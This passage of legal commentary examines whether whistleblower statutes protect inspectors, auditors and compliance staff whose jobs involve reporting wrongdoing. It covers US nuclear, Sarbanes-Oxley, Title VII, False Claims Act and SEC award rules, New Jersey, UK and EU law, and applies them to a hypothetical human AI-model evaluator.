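Six months later, the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984). Charles Atchison was an inspector at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. In one report, he described defective welds near those he was assigned to inspect, and a later inspection confirmed some of the defects. A superior wrote that Atchison "refuses to limit his scope of responsibility", and the company dismissed him. The administrative law judge who ruled in his favour also found that he had lied on his job application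 and that his testimony should not be believed without independent support.

The Fifth Circuit held that the Act did not protect Atchison's reports because he had made them only inside the company, without contacting any "competent organ of government". The electrician who told the site manager about the weld would have lost for the same reason, so the exclusion did not depend on a person's job duties. An inspector who took his findings to the NRC would at least have avoided this objection, even if inspecting welds was his job.

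The court did, however, criticize *Mackowiak*'s reasoning about job duties. It argued that if the law protects inspectors because their job is to enforce safety rules, the same reasoning covers the engineers and architects who design the plant. Company officers must enforce the rules too, so the court saw no principled place to stop. This is a fair objection to the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, which depended on the inspectors' special role. It is weaker against the view that jobs make no difference, because on that view engineers and architects should have protection when they report safety violations. But engineers disagree about safety all the time, and a court would still need some way to separate those disagreements from reports of violations.

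The Tenth Circuit agreed with *Mackowiak* in *Kansas Gas & Electric Company v. Brock* (1985). James Wells inspected equipment before workers installed it at the Wolf Creek plant. On 20 June 1983 he reported safety problems, and his superiors told him the same day that he was losing his job because he could not get along with his colleagues. He protested that his safety reports were the real reason, and they gave him a second chance. In early August he filed another safety report. His supervisor then gave him 48 hours to produce proof of qualifications that a background check had failed to verify. Wells missed the deadline and the company dismissed him. He found the papers within two weeks, but the company would not take him back. It had not dismissed other employees in comparable jobs whose backgrounds it had similar trouble verifying.

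The company argued that Congress protected internal complaints explicitly when it wanted to. In 1977 Congress had amended the mine-safety law to cover complaints to a mine's operator, but the nuclear provision it passed the following year had no such words. The Fifth Circuit had found a similar argument at least as convincing as the Secretary's. The Tenth Circuit rejected it because the Senate report on the mining amendment endorsed earlier decisions that had protected internal complaints under the old wording. This suggested that Congress had added the words to correct courts that had misread the law, and that the nuclear provision, which was modelled on the old wording, gave the same protection.

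The company asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict, but in *Kansas Gas and Elec. Co. v. Brock* (1986) the Court declined to hear the case, with three justices dissenting. For the next six years, an inspector's protection for internal reports depended partly on where the plant was.

### What Congress settled in 1992

In October 1992 Congress amended the nuclear law to protect an employee who "notified his employer of an alleged violation", in the words of OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*. A committee report from the U.S. House of Representatives (1992) explained that the amendment was meant to cover employees who notify their employer rather than a federal regulator. The amendment therefore settled who could receive a protected report, but neither the new clause nor the committee's explanation mentions job duties.

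For inspectors, the effect is nearly the same as if Congress had mentioned them, because an inspector who tells his employer about a violation has "notified his employer" in the ordinary sense of the words. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) includes comments by staff of the department's administrative judges that the amendment ratified the position in *Mackowiak* and *Kansas Gas*, both of which concerned inspectors. These comments are not evidence of what Congress intended, but an employer who wanted to exclude inspectors after 1992 would have to argue that Congress adopted the result of two inspectors' cases and left inspectors out.

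Congress also extended the filing deadline from 30 days to 180 and made claims easier to win. The employee now had to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, and an employer that claimed it would have punished the employee anyway had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

The Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Regulatory History* (1994) explains that the changes applied only to nuclear claims filed on or after 24 October 1992. The dispute over internal reports continued under the environmental statutes. The department's staff noted that, in a Clean Air Act case, the Fifth Circuit appeared to have kept to its position. In 1993 another appeals court protected internal complaints under the Federal Water Pollution Control Act, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Passaic Valley Sewerage Comm'rs v. Department of Labor*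 (1993).

The new clause covers only notice of an alleged violation, but much inspection work involves arguing about how serious a known problem is. For other reports, employees have to rely on the old wording about "any other action", and courts have required such reports to concern safety "definitively and specifically". The Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2015) describes *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2014), in which an employee disagreed with a supervisor about which department should fix a breach of the plant's access policy and how severe a later breach was. A federal trial court held that these arguments were not protected, because nobody disputed that the company would deal with the breaches.

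A similar rule would protect only some of what the invented AI evaluator did. She alleged a violation when she objected that the release would break the company's published framework. If she had argued only that a score of 7 should be labelled red instead of amber, her position would have been much like that of the employee in *Sanders*. A colleague from the sales department who made the same argument would have lost too, so the limit is consistent with the view that a person's job makes no difference.

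### Auditors under Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who provide information about certain kinds of fraud or breaches of securities rules, even if only to a supervisor. Its protected-activity clause does not mention job duties either. The leading decision on internal auditors is *Robinson v. Morgan Stanley* (2010), from the Administrative Review Board, which hears whistleblower appeals within the Labor Department.

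Robinson was a senior auditor in the company's Discover card business. The Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2010) lists seven concerns she raised, from employees' use of mobile phones to when the business recorded losses from customers' bankruptcies. The Board found that only the bankruptcy concern was protected. It involved a potential effect of $8 million, and Robinson reasonably believed that the practice broke banking rules and could misstate the company's finances. The other six were complaints about management decisions and spending, which the Act does not cover unless they directly involve the listed kinds of fraud or a securities violation.

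The judge who first heard the case thought that even the bankruptcy concern was unprotected if Robinson raised it as part of her auditing duties. He relied on *Sasse*, the environmental prosecutor's case. The Board disagreed, because nothing in Sarbanes-Oxley indicates that a report "must involve actions outside the complainant's assigned duties". The Board could protect an auditor's report without protecting everything an auditor writes, since the limits on subject matter had already excluded six of her seven concerns. This partly answers the fear that every criticism by an auditor will become a legal claim.

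Robinson still lost, because the Board found that Morgan Stanley had dismissed her for poor performance. She had first raised the bankruptcy issue in 2001 and suffered no retaliation then. Over the next three years the company put her on two performance plans and collected reviews from supervisors, co-workers and people whose work she had audited. In early 2004 she sent a memorandum about problems going back to 2001, and the company investigated them. The Board found that she had continued to miss deadlines, reject feedback and get into confrontations. The missed deadlines are better evidence of poor performance than the views of people she had audited, who may have had their own reasons to dislike her work.

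Federal trial courts have followed the Board. In *Yang v. Navigators Group* (2014), a chief risk officer alleged that the company had dismissed her for repeatedly reporting poor risk controls. The company replied that reporting risks was "part and parcel of her job". The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2015) records that the court rejected this defence, citing *Robinson* and an earlier trial-court decision that had relied on it, and let the claim go ahead.

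Other courts are free to disagree. *Riddle*, the Tennessee case about a bank's security investigator, reached the opposite result a year after *Robinson*. The court in *Yang* followed the Board partly because agency decisions were entitled to some deference. That part of its reasoning is less secure since 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. A court can still adopt the Board's point about the missing words if it finds it persuasive, because that point does not depend on deference.

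An oversight job can also help the employee. In *Stewart v. Doral Financial Corp.* (2014), the company's principal accounting officer warned its audit committee that the company might misreport its finances. The Department of Labor's digest reports that a court in Puerto Rico asked what a reasonable person with his training and experience would have believed. His responsibility for the accuracy of the accounts made it more plausible that his fear was reasonable. A court can hold that a person's job makes no difference to whether they can make a protected disclosure and still consider their expertise when judging whether their belief was reasonable.

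### New Jersey's "watchdog" employees

The fullest judicial statement of this view is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Lippman v. Ethicon, Inc* (2015), decided under the state's Conscientious Employee Protection Act. Joel Lippman, a doctor, was vice president of medical affairs at Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. He alleged that the company dismissed him for repeatedly urging it to recall products he considered dangerous. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck, a law firm, Ethicon said it dismissed him for an inappropriate relationship with someone who worked directly for him. It also argued that he could not be a whistleblower because giving such advice was his job.

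The trial court accepted the argument about his job. It relied on *Massarano v. New Jersey Transit*, in which a lower appeal court had ruled against a security operations manager who had reported confidentiality problems to her employer. The National Law Review's *Whistleblow While You Work* quotes that court as saying she "was merely doing her job". Lippman had admitted that his advice on recalls was part of his duties, so under *Massarano* his case ended before anyone decided why Ethicon had dismissed him.

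In 2013 the same lower appeal court considered *Massarano* and reversed that result. Swartz Legal's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds That Protections of State Whistleblower Statute Apply* explains that the judges thought the exclusion was inconsistent with the Act's protective purpose and its definition of an employee. They also regarded watchdog employees as especially vulnerable to retaliation. But they required these employees, unlike other employees, to show that they had exhausted internal means of securing compliance or had refused to take part in the wrongdoing.

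The state supreme court kept the protection and removed the extra requirement. Seyfarth's *New Jersey Supreme Court* (2015) quotes the court's description of watchdog employees as those whose duties involve "knowing or securing compliance with a relevant standard of care". The National Law Review reports that the court relied on the Act's broad definition of "employee", its lack of an exemption for compliance staff, and its purpose of encouraging people to report wrongdoing at work. The court expressly rejected *Massarano*. Lippman's case went back to the trial court, where he still had to prove that his advice on recalls, and not the alleged relationship, led to his dismissal.

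An internal evaluator in New Jersey would probably fit the court's description of a watchdog, but the same rules would apply either way. The court used the term to identify the people Ethicon wanted to exclude, and held that ordinary rules apply to them.

### Rejecting the manager rule

Two federal appeals courts have taken a similar approach to Title VII, the discrimination statute. Neil DeMasters, the plaintiff in *DeMasters v. Carilion Clinic* (2015), worked for a clinic's employee assistance programme, which gave staff confidential help with problems. A hospital worker complained to him of sexual harassment by a manager. DeMasters helped the man take his complaint to the human-resources department and later told the department that it was handling the aftermath badly. The worker sued, and the clinic settled. According to DeMasters, managers then asked why he had not taken the employer's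 side, and dismissed him shortly afterwards.

The trial court dismissed his claim, partly because of the manager rule. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and its neighbours, reinstated it. Title VII protects an employee who has "opposed any practice" that the statute forbids, and the court found that nothing in those words depends on the employee's job description. It also thought the manager rule would discourage the people best placed to deal with discrimination from speaking about it.

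The facts made this a good test, because DeMasters was doing his job when he helped the worker and was also taking the worker's side against the clinic. The ruling covers both. If the court had only required him to oppose the employer, he could have won without a decision on the manager rule.

*Patterson v. Georgia Pacific* (2022) was an easier case on its facts. Marie Patterson, a human-resources manager, had testified in a pregnancy-discrimination case against a former employer. Her manager at Georgia Pacific dismissed her soon after learning of this. Testifying about an earlier employer was hardly part of her duties at Georgia Pacific, but the company argued that the manager rule applied because her testimony concerned her work as a human-resources manager. The Eleventh Circuit refused to add an exception for managers that Congress had not written. It also held that opposing a former employer's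 discrimination is protected.

Neither decision removes the need to oppose a practice that Title VII forbids, so Janet Brush, the Sears investigator, might lose even today.

### Laws that mention job duties

A legislature can avoid most of this litigation by addressing job duties directly. California did so in 2013, when it amended section 1102.5(b) of its Labor Code to cover reports whether or not making them is part of the employee's job. An employer in California can no longer defeat an auditor's claim by showing that the auditor's job included making such reports.

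Congress used similar words in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. It protects people who report breaches of the money-laundering laws to their employer, "including as part of the job duties" of the person reporting. Banks employ large compliance departments to find suspicious transactions, so a law that excluded reports made as part of the job would have left unprotected many of the people most likely to find a breach.

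The Act also fails to cover many of them because its ban on retaliation does not apply to federally insured banks and credit unions. Their staff must rely on older banking laws that protect reports to regulators or the Attorney General. A compliance officer at an insured bank who reports a problem only to her manager can therefore fall outside both the Act and the older laws, while the Act's express wording covers someone doing the same work at a money-transfer company.

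The express wording does not change the other parts of a claim. In California, the hypothetical evaluator's employer could not object that testing models was her job, but it could still argue that her test report disclosed no violation, or that it had dismissed her for careless testing.

### Silence in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a "worker" who discloses information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a listed wrong, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. A report to the employer can qualify. The Act has no exception for people whose job is to make such reports.

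British law also suits oversight staff better than American law often does. Under section 43L, telling someone what he already knows counts as a disclosure, so the *Huffman* court's objection to treating a report to the wrongdoer as a disclosure would not apply. The Court of Appeal held in *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017) that a worker need not be motivated mainly by the public interest, provided she reasonably believes that the disclosure serves it. An auditor who reports a fraud mainly because it is her job can therefore qualify for protection.

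Employment tribunals have applied the Act to reports of this kind. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the tribunal accepted that a bank's head of financial audit had made protected disclosures in her work, although her whistleblowing claim over her dismissal failed for a different reason.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 also does not address job duties. It requires member states to protect people who acquire information about certain breaches of EU law "in a work-related context", which naturally includes information an auditor finds during an audit. The Directive leaves in place national rules on legal and medical privilege, classified information and the secrecy of judges' deliberations. Its drafters evidently considered which occupations needed special treatment and did not include auditors or compliance officers.

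The Directive creates a different difficulty because it protects internal reports made in accordance with its rules on reporting channels, which many employers must set up. An auditor normally sends her findings to her manager or an audit committee, so an employer could argue that they are ordinary work documents and that she never used the channel. The same objection would apply to a clerk who told only his manager, but auditors are more likely to face it because they already have a usual route for their reports. National laws differ on how strictly they define the channel, so an auditor is safer sending a serious finding through the official channel as well.

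### Can judges add an exception to a silent statute?

The argument from silence has an obvious weakness, which is that courts have repeatedly disagreed about silent statutes.

| Statute | Words the courts interpreted | Reports protected | Reports not protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear law before 1992 | "any other action" | *Mackowiak*, *Kansas Gas* | *Brown & Root*, because they were internal |
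| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | "provide information" | *Robinson*, *Yang* | *Riddle* |
| Title VII | "opposed any practice" | *DeMasters*, *Patterson* | *Brush* |
| New Jersey's whistleblower act | "employee" and the acts it protects | *Lippman* | *Massarano* |

Judges who rule against oversight staff usually interpret a word in the statute narrowly and rarely claim to be adding an exception. In *Huffman* the word was "disclosure", and in the Title VII cases it was "opposed". The statute's verb therefore matters. An inspector who files a report has plainly notified his employer and provided information, but whether he has "opposed" anything is less clear, particularly if his report is neutral.

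When a legislature mentions job duties in one statute, employees may find it harder to claim protection under statutes that don't mention them. Congress wrote "including as part of the job duties" into the money-laundering law in 2020 but has not added it to Sarbanes-Oxley. An employer can argue, as Kansas Gas & Electric did about the mining law, that Congress knows how to protect reports in the line of duty and chose not to. An employee can respond with the Tenth Circuit's reasoning that a legislature may add words because courts have misread earlier ones, in which case the new words confirm what the older statute always meant. But the Tenth Circuit relied on a committee report that said so, and a court without similar evidence could reasonably decide either way.

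Even so, a statute's silence is better evidence for coverage than for exclusion. The word "employee" as it stands includes an auditor, so a judge who excludes her has to explain why it leaves out a group that the legislature never mentioned. The usual explanation is that protecting auditors would fill the courts with ordinary workplace disagreements. *Robinson* and *Sanders* suggest that limits on subject matter, which apply to everyone, can deal with many of those disagreements.

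But an employee cannot know which judge she will get, and a later correction by the legislature may not help her. Congress took eight years to overturn the result in *Brown & Root*, and did so only for new claims. A Texas inspector who had lost a claim over an internal report in 1985 gained nothing from the amendment.

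## The view that investigators are covered only on conditions

Some legislatures and courts protect oversight staff but require something extra from them before treating an ordinary work report as whistleblowing. Supporters of this approach agree that an employer should not dismiss an auditor for refusing to hide a fraud, but they accept that her manager has to be able to judge her reports.

A US Senate committee made the argument in 2012, in a passage the Merit Systems Protection Board quoted in *Salazar v. Department of Veterans Affairs* (2022). The committee wrote that personnel decisions about an auditor would ordinarily depend on her track record of disclosing wrongdoing, so a law against any decision made because of a disclosure would "sweep too broadly". Read literally, such a law would stop a manager from giving a low rating for a bad audit. But the committee also wanted to protect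 an auditor who suffers retaliation "for refusing to water down a report".

It is hard to find a sign that separates a bad audit from an honest one. The law for federal employees uses the employer's motive as the test, while courts applying the False Claims Act look at what the employee told her employer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, usually makes auditors wait before they can qualify for a whistleblower award, but this condition doesn't affect whether they are protected.

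### Proof of motive for federal investigators

The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 added section 2302(f)(2) to title 5 of the U.S. Code. The section originally protected a disclosure made in the normal course of an employee's duties if an official had acted against the employee "in reprisal for the disclosure". This overturned *Willis*, the soil-inspection case, but it also placed what the Senate committee called a "slightly higher burden" on these employees. The committee said they would have to show both that the agency acted because of the disclosure and that it had an improper, retaliatory motive.

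The 2012 text did not say which employees had to meet the extra burden. Everyone has normal duties, and many people notice wrongdoing while carrying them out. Administrative judges began applying the burden to employees who were not investigators. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Amicus Briefs Argue Against Additional Burden in Whistleblower Cases* (2016) describes two such employees, a purchasing agent named Acha and a teacher named Benton-Flores. The Office argued that the burden should apply only to employees whose job specifically included regularly investigating and reporting wrongdoing, not to those with only a general duty to report it.

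The older cases supported this argument. Even *Huffman* protected an employee who had a duty to report wrongdoing but was not assigned to investigate it. If the 2012 wording applied to her, an Act meant to strengthen protection had left her worse off. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* quotes the Office as calling that result "perverse".

Congress amended the section in December 2017, after the Office asked it to clarify the wording. The extra requirement now applies only to an employee "the principal job function of whom is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing", and only to disclosures she makes in the normal course of her duties.

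Anthony Salazar's case shows how much the conditions matter. He supervised drivers for the Department of Veterans Affairs in Los Angeles. In October 2013 he emailed his supervisor that a programme for homeless veterans had left vehicle keys and fuel cards where nearly anyone could take them. In a second email, to his supervisor and the supervisor's boss, he wrote that 30 of the programme's 88 vehicles were unaccounted for and that fraud was suspected on ten cards. An internal inquiry faulted the supervisor, who received a letter of counselling. Over the following months the supervisor delayed Salazar's training, gave him new performance standards and put him on an improvement plan. The department removed Salazar from his job in February 2015.

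In 2016 an administrative judge found that Salazar had made the reports as part of his normal duties. The judge applied the extra requirement, found too little evidence of a retaliatory motive, and ruled for the department. The Office of Special Counsel had opposed this approach. Government Executive's *Special Counsel Argues Against VA's Bid for More Proof from Whistleblowers* (2016) reported the office's argument that the requirement should apply only to a relatively small group of employees whose normal work involves reporting wrongdoing.

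The Board agreed in December 2022. It accepted that Salazar had reported as part of his normal duties, but found that his main job was supervising staff and that an item in his job description about conducting "audits as directed" did not change that. The Board also held that the 2017 wording applied to his case, although the events were earlier, because the new wording merely clarified what Congress had meant in 2012.

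Without the extra requirement, Salazar had shown enough to shift the burden of proof to the department, because his supervisor knew about the emails and the department removed Salazar less than two years later. The Board sent the case back to let the department try to prove that it would have taken the same actions anyway. It told the judge to give weight to the supervisor's testimony that the letter "didn't make [his] day" and that he held Salazar partly responsible for it. The Board did not decide whether the department had retaliated.

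The table compares what Salazar had to prove with what an agency investigator must prove about a report made in the normal course of her work.

| What has to be proved | Ordinary employee | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| She reasonably believed that the report revealed a listed kind of wrongdoing | Employee proves it | Employee proves it |
| The report contributed to the agency's action | Employee proves it; knowledge and timing can be enough | Same |
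| The agency acted with an improper, retaliatory motive | Not required | Employee proves it |
| The agency would have done the same without the report | Agency proves it, by clear and convincing evidence | Same |

The extra requirement deals with the problem described in *Huffman*'s footnote, that someone who reports every week can always show that her employer knew of a recent report. An investigator can still use timing as evidence, but she also needs to persuade the judge that the agency meant to punish her.

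In *Williams v. Department of Defense* (2023), the Merit Systems Protection Board held that a claimant does not need to establish a retaliatory motive to get a hearing. Nikesha Williams, a quality specialist who checked a defence contractor's work at a Raytheon plant in Massachusetts, alleged that her agency fired her during her probationary period for reporting failures to meet requirements. An administrative judge dismissed her case without a hearing because she had not plausibly alleged a retaliatory motive. The Board reversed his decision, holding that motive is something to prove at the hearing. This matters because much of the evidence of a manager's motive is in the manager's emails and testimony, which an employee may not see until the case is under way.

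The judge must first decide whether investigating and disclosing wrongdoing was Williams's principal job, and whether she made the reports in the normal course of it. If either answer is no, the ordinary rules apply. If both are yes, the judge considers any direct evidence of hostility and five kinds of circumstantial evidence:

- whether the officials knew about the report and acted soon enough afterwards to suggest reprisal
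- how strong their stated reasons were
- whether the report accused those officials personally
- whether they had a motive to retaliate
- whether they treated similar employees who had made no disclosures the same way.

The strength of the agency's reasons, its officials' motive and its treatment of similar employees are also the main factors the Board weighs when an agency tries to prove that it would have acted anyway. An investigator and her agency therefore argue over much of the same evidence twice, and the first time she has the burden of proof. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses, and the agency never has to meet its own, much heavier burden. An ordinary employee with the same evidence would win, provided she had shown that the report contributed to the decision. The Senate committee's phrase "slightly higher" understates this difference.

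### An aviation inspector's case

Kim Farrington's case tested the condition on someone much closer to a professional investigator. According to her *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Farrington, 2025), she inspected cabin safety for the Federal Aviation Administration and specialised in how the airline AirTran trained its flight attendants. In March 2003 an AirTran plane made an emergency landing in New York, and the attendants struggled to open the emergency exit in its tail. Several passengers were hurt.

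Farrington sent an eleven-page report to a manager four or five levels above her. She gave a copy to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, and told its staff that AirTran was training flight attendants on a mock-up of the wrong aircraft. AirTran then asked that she be removed from overseeing it. Her agency restricted her duties and in 2004 proposed to dismiss her, saying she was unavailable for work. She said the proposed dismissal was also retaliation.

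The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled against her in March 2023. It held that all her disclosures, including those to the accident investigators, came within the normal course of her duties. Her job description mentioned investigating accidents and communicating findings to regional managers, and inspectors often took disagreements to a higher level. She had never contacted this manager about a work issue before, but the Board still treated her report as made through normal channels. It agreed with the administrative judge that she had not proved reprisal, so it did not decide whether the agency could show it would have acted anyway.

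The order does not bind the Board in later cases. The Federal Circuit affirmed it without giving reasons in *Farrington v. Department of Transportation* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, according to the Fed Circuit Blog's *Farrington v. Department of Transportation* (2025), but that refusal was not a ruling on whether the Board was right.

Grassley and Wyden (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Senators Charles Grassley and Ron Wyden*, had urged the Court to take the case. The senators, joined by three advocacy groups, complained that the Board had relied on a general job description and had never explicitly found that Farrington's principal job was to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. The administrative judge had found that the section covered her as a safety inspector, but the Board added no analysis of its own. The complaint is serious because the 2017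 amendment was meant to stop agencies from applying the requirement to employees just because their job descriptions mention investigations.

The senators also argued that the Board's test makes the agency's burden of proof pointless, because whether the employee proves retaliation already decides the case. This goes too far, because an agency could admit that a manager wanted revenge on an investigator and still show that it would have dismissed her for something else, such as leaking the names of confidential witnesses. But the argument does fit Farrington's case, where the agency never had to meet its burden.

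As an alternative, the senators proposed that an investigator should have to show only that retaliation was one motive among several. This standard fits both the words "in reprisal" and the committee's description of the burden as slight, and nothing in *Williams* clearly rules it out.

Suppose a law with the same condition covered the invented AI evaluator. Her principal job is to look for dangerous abilities in models, and a model passing a biological-risk test is not misconduct. She could argue that she investigates products, not misconduct, and so does not have to prove motive. The company would compare her to Farrington, whose job was to check whether an airline followed safety rules. Her argument would be stronger if she only measured what models can do than if she also had to certify that the company was following its published framework.

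### Notice under the False Claims Act

Under the False Claims Act, informers can sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. The Act has also prohibited retaliation since 1986, and until 2009 this protection covered acts done in furtherance of a lawsuit under the Act. Courts therefore asked whether the employer knew that the employee's conduct might lead to a lawsuit. In *Hutchins v. Wilentz*, the Third Circuit held that an employee was protected only if the employer was on notice of the "distinct possibility" of litigation.

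Oversight staff had particular trouble meeting this test, because gathering evidence and criticising the company look like part of their routine work. Courts therefore required them to do something to distinguish a step towards litigation from that work.

The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Robertson v. Bell Helicopter Textron, Inc* (Davis, 1994) is an early example. George Robertson's job included documenting costs that Bell charged to the government, and he claimed that Bell had dismissed him for looking into possible overcharging. He lost because he had never told the company that he thought the charges were unlawful. According to the Northern District of Texas's 1993 decision in the same case, he first mentioned improper charging to an equal-opportunity officer the day after he received notice of his layoff, and when she asked for details he said he had no evidence of fraud. An employee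 with no oversight duties would probably have lost on those facts too.

*Ramseyer v. Century Healthcare Corp.* (1996) tested the rule more directly. Cheryl Ramseyer worked for a mental-health provider, where her duties included checking that it followed the rules of Medicaid, the public health-insurance programme for people on low incomes. She told her superiors that it was breaking them. The Tenth Circuit held that this did not put the provider on notice that she might go to the government or bring a lawsuit, because monitoring and reporting such problems was her job and she had not suggested that she might do either.

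In *Eberhardt v. Integrated Design & Construction* (1999), the Fourth Circuit explained that an employee assigned to investigate fraud can give notice without announcing a lawsuit. Describing the employer's conduct as illegal or fraudulent, or recommending that it bring in lawyers, can be enough. The condition is therefore much easier to meet than the phrase "going beyond the job" implies. An auditor can meet it in the usual report to the usual manager by stating plainly that the invoices look like fraud on the government.

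Reporting to someone outside the usual chain can also count toward protection. In *Singletary v. Howard University* (Millett, 2019), veterinarian Sylvia Singletary said the university had dismissed her for objecting to the treatment of its research animals. She had complained to her superiors and to the federal agency that funded research there. The D.C. Circuit allowed her claim to proceed, over one judge's dissent. Her contact with the agency made it harder for the university to say that it had seen only routine veterinary advice.

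Congress changed the retaliation clause in 2009 to also cover efforts to stop violations of the Act, so an employee no longer needs to have been moving towards a lawsuit. But as the court explained in *Armstrong v. Arcanum Grp*, the employer must still have acted "because of" the protected conduct, so whoever retaliated must have known about it.

The amendment should have made the heavier burden on oversight staff hard to defend. A routine audit report gives a manager no reason to expect a lawsuit, but a report that warns of fraud and asks the company to correct it is plainly an effort to stop the fraud, and the manager who reads it knows that. The Fourth Circuit moved toward this view in *Grant v. United Airlines* (2018), a case about an employee's reports of improper repairs to military aircraft. It held that the "distinct possibility" of litigation is the wrong test for efforts to stop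 a violation, and that the employee instead needs an objectively reasonable belief that the employer is violating the Act or soon will.

In *United States ex rel. Reed v. KeyPoint Government Solutions* (2019), the Tenth Circuit kept the heavier burden, which requires compliance staff to show that they did more than perform their assigned duties. Julie Reed was a senior quality control analyst at a company that carried out background checks for the federal government. The National Law Review's *Tenth Circuit Confirms Compliance Employees Must Satisfy Heavier Burden* reports her claim that she saw systemic violations of the company's federal contract. The court applied the heavier burden and upheld the dismissal of her retaliation claim, but it revived her separate claims about the alleged fraud.

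The best defence of *Reed* is that quality reports often describe breaches of contract, and most breaches are not fraud. A manager may read many reports of incomplete background checks without realising that the writer is accusing the company of cheating the government. That is a reason to ask whether the report made the accusation clear, but the same question is fair for any employee's report, and it does not justify requiring more of a quality analyst than of a receptionist who sends the same email.

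Employees still lose claims under the amended Act when their employer lacked notice. The Tenth Circuit (2022) ruled against an employee named Sorenson because his employer had no notice that his complaints concerned violations of the Act. The Fifth Circuit (2023) still cited *Robertson* in the case of an employee named Toledo, who admitted that she had never used words like "fraud" or "illegal" with the relevant manager. The court was willing to assume that some of her conduct was protected, but found that the people who dismissed her did not know about it. An auditor in Texas is therefore still safer using those words where her evidence supports them.

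The invented evaluator's score of 7 would not be enough to satisfy the *Eberhardt* test. Her objection at the release meeting would probably satisfy it if she said that releasing the model would break the law, but might not if she said only that she was uncomfortable with the release.

### Awards are separate from protection

The Employment Law Group, a firm that represented Reed, reports in *U.S. Government Rewards Whistleblower for Role in Security Clearance Fraud Case* that the government eventually rewarded her for her part in the case. She had no remedy for losing her job under the retaliation clause of the same Act. A whistleblower's right to a reward for useful information depends on different rules from her right to keep her job.

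The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the SEC pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The whistleblower must provide "original information", which has to come from her own knowledge or analysis. Under the SEC's Rule 21F-4, information does not normally qualify if she obtained it because her main duties were compliance or internal audit. The same exclusion applies to staff of outside firms that a company hires to do that work or to investigate possible violations.

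Coverage is conditional because the company already pays investigators and auditors to find violations and help correct them. If an auditor could earn several million dollars by taking a finding straight to the SEC, she would have a strong incentive not to tell the audit committee, and the company would have less reason to trust its auditors with information.

The exclusion has three exceptions:

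- She reasonably believes that reporting to the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
- She reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation of the misconduct.
- At least 120 days have passed since she reported internally to the audit committee, the chief legal or compliance officer, or her supervisor. If she learned of the problem in circumstances indicating that those people already knew, the 120 days run from when she learned of it.

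If an internal auditor at a listed company reports inflated sales figures to the chief compliance officer on 2 March 2026, the 120 days end on 30 June. If nothing has happened by then, she can take the information to the SEC and may qualify for an award. On 1 May, only 60 days will have passed, so she would need one of the other exceptions to qualify. The risk of waiting is that another employee could reach the SEC first.

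Auditors have received awards in this way. In August 2014 the SEC announced an award of more than $300,000 to an employee with audit and compliance duties who had reported wrongdoing internally and went to the SEC after the company failed to act within 120 days. In April 2015 it awarded between $1.4 million and $1.6 million to a compliance officer under the exception for preventing substantial injury. The exclusion therefore delays awards to many auditors but does not rule them out.

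An auditor who cannot receive an award can still be protected against retaliation, because the SEC's Rule 21F-2 does not require whistleblowers to meet the award conditions to be protected. But Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), a property company had dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. The Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's retaliation clause did not protect him, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. Since 2020, the SEC's rules have also required that information to be in writing.

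The government had argued that this reading would harm auditors and lawyers, because other rules require some of them to report inside the company first. Justice Ginsburg replied for the Court that Dodd-Frank protects them as soon as they also report to the SEC, and that it then covers retaliation for their internal reports too. Employees who report only internally can still use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it is often a worse option. They must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, while Dodd-Frank lets whistleblowers sue directly in federal court, gives them several years to do so, and doubles their back pay.

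If the company dismisses the auditor on 1 May 2026, while she is waiting for the 120 days to end, she has no Dodd-Frank claim, because she has not yet told the SEC. She has until 28 October to file under Sarbanes-Oxley, where the Labor Department's decision in *Robinson* supports her, though a few courts may not. If she had written to the SEC on 3 March, she would have had Dodd-Frank protection when she was dismissed, but she would probably have given up the award unless one of the urgent exceptions applied.

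### Do the conditions make people escalate too soon?

The main objection to these conditions is that they encourage oversight staff to escalate too early. Good practice is usually to escalate gradually. Under the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a chief auditor who thinks management has accepted too much risk should discuss it with senior managers first, and go to the board if that fails. A careful investigator also avoids calling something fraud until she has heard the other side. If protection depends on making an accusation or going outside the company, her lawyer will advise her to do so early.

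Federal law created this incentive under *Huffman*. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010), a guide to the rules before the 2012 Act, told employees to avoid normal channels if the disclosure was part of their normal duties.

Supporters can answer that the current conditions require less than this. Section 2302(f)(2) protects an investigator who uses the normal channel if she can prove the agency's motive. *Eberhardt* requires her to be clear about what she suspects, but she can do that in the same report to the same manager. The SEC's 120-day exception encourages her to give the company time to fix the problem. Only *Digital Realty* requires her to report outside the company, and she can fall back on Sarbanes-Oxley.

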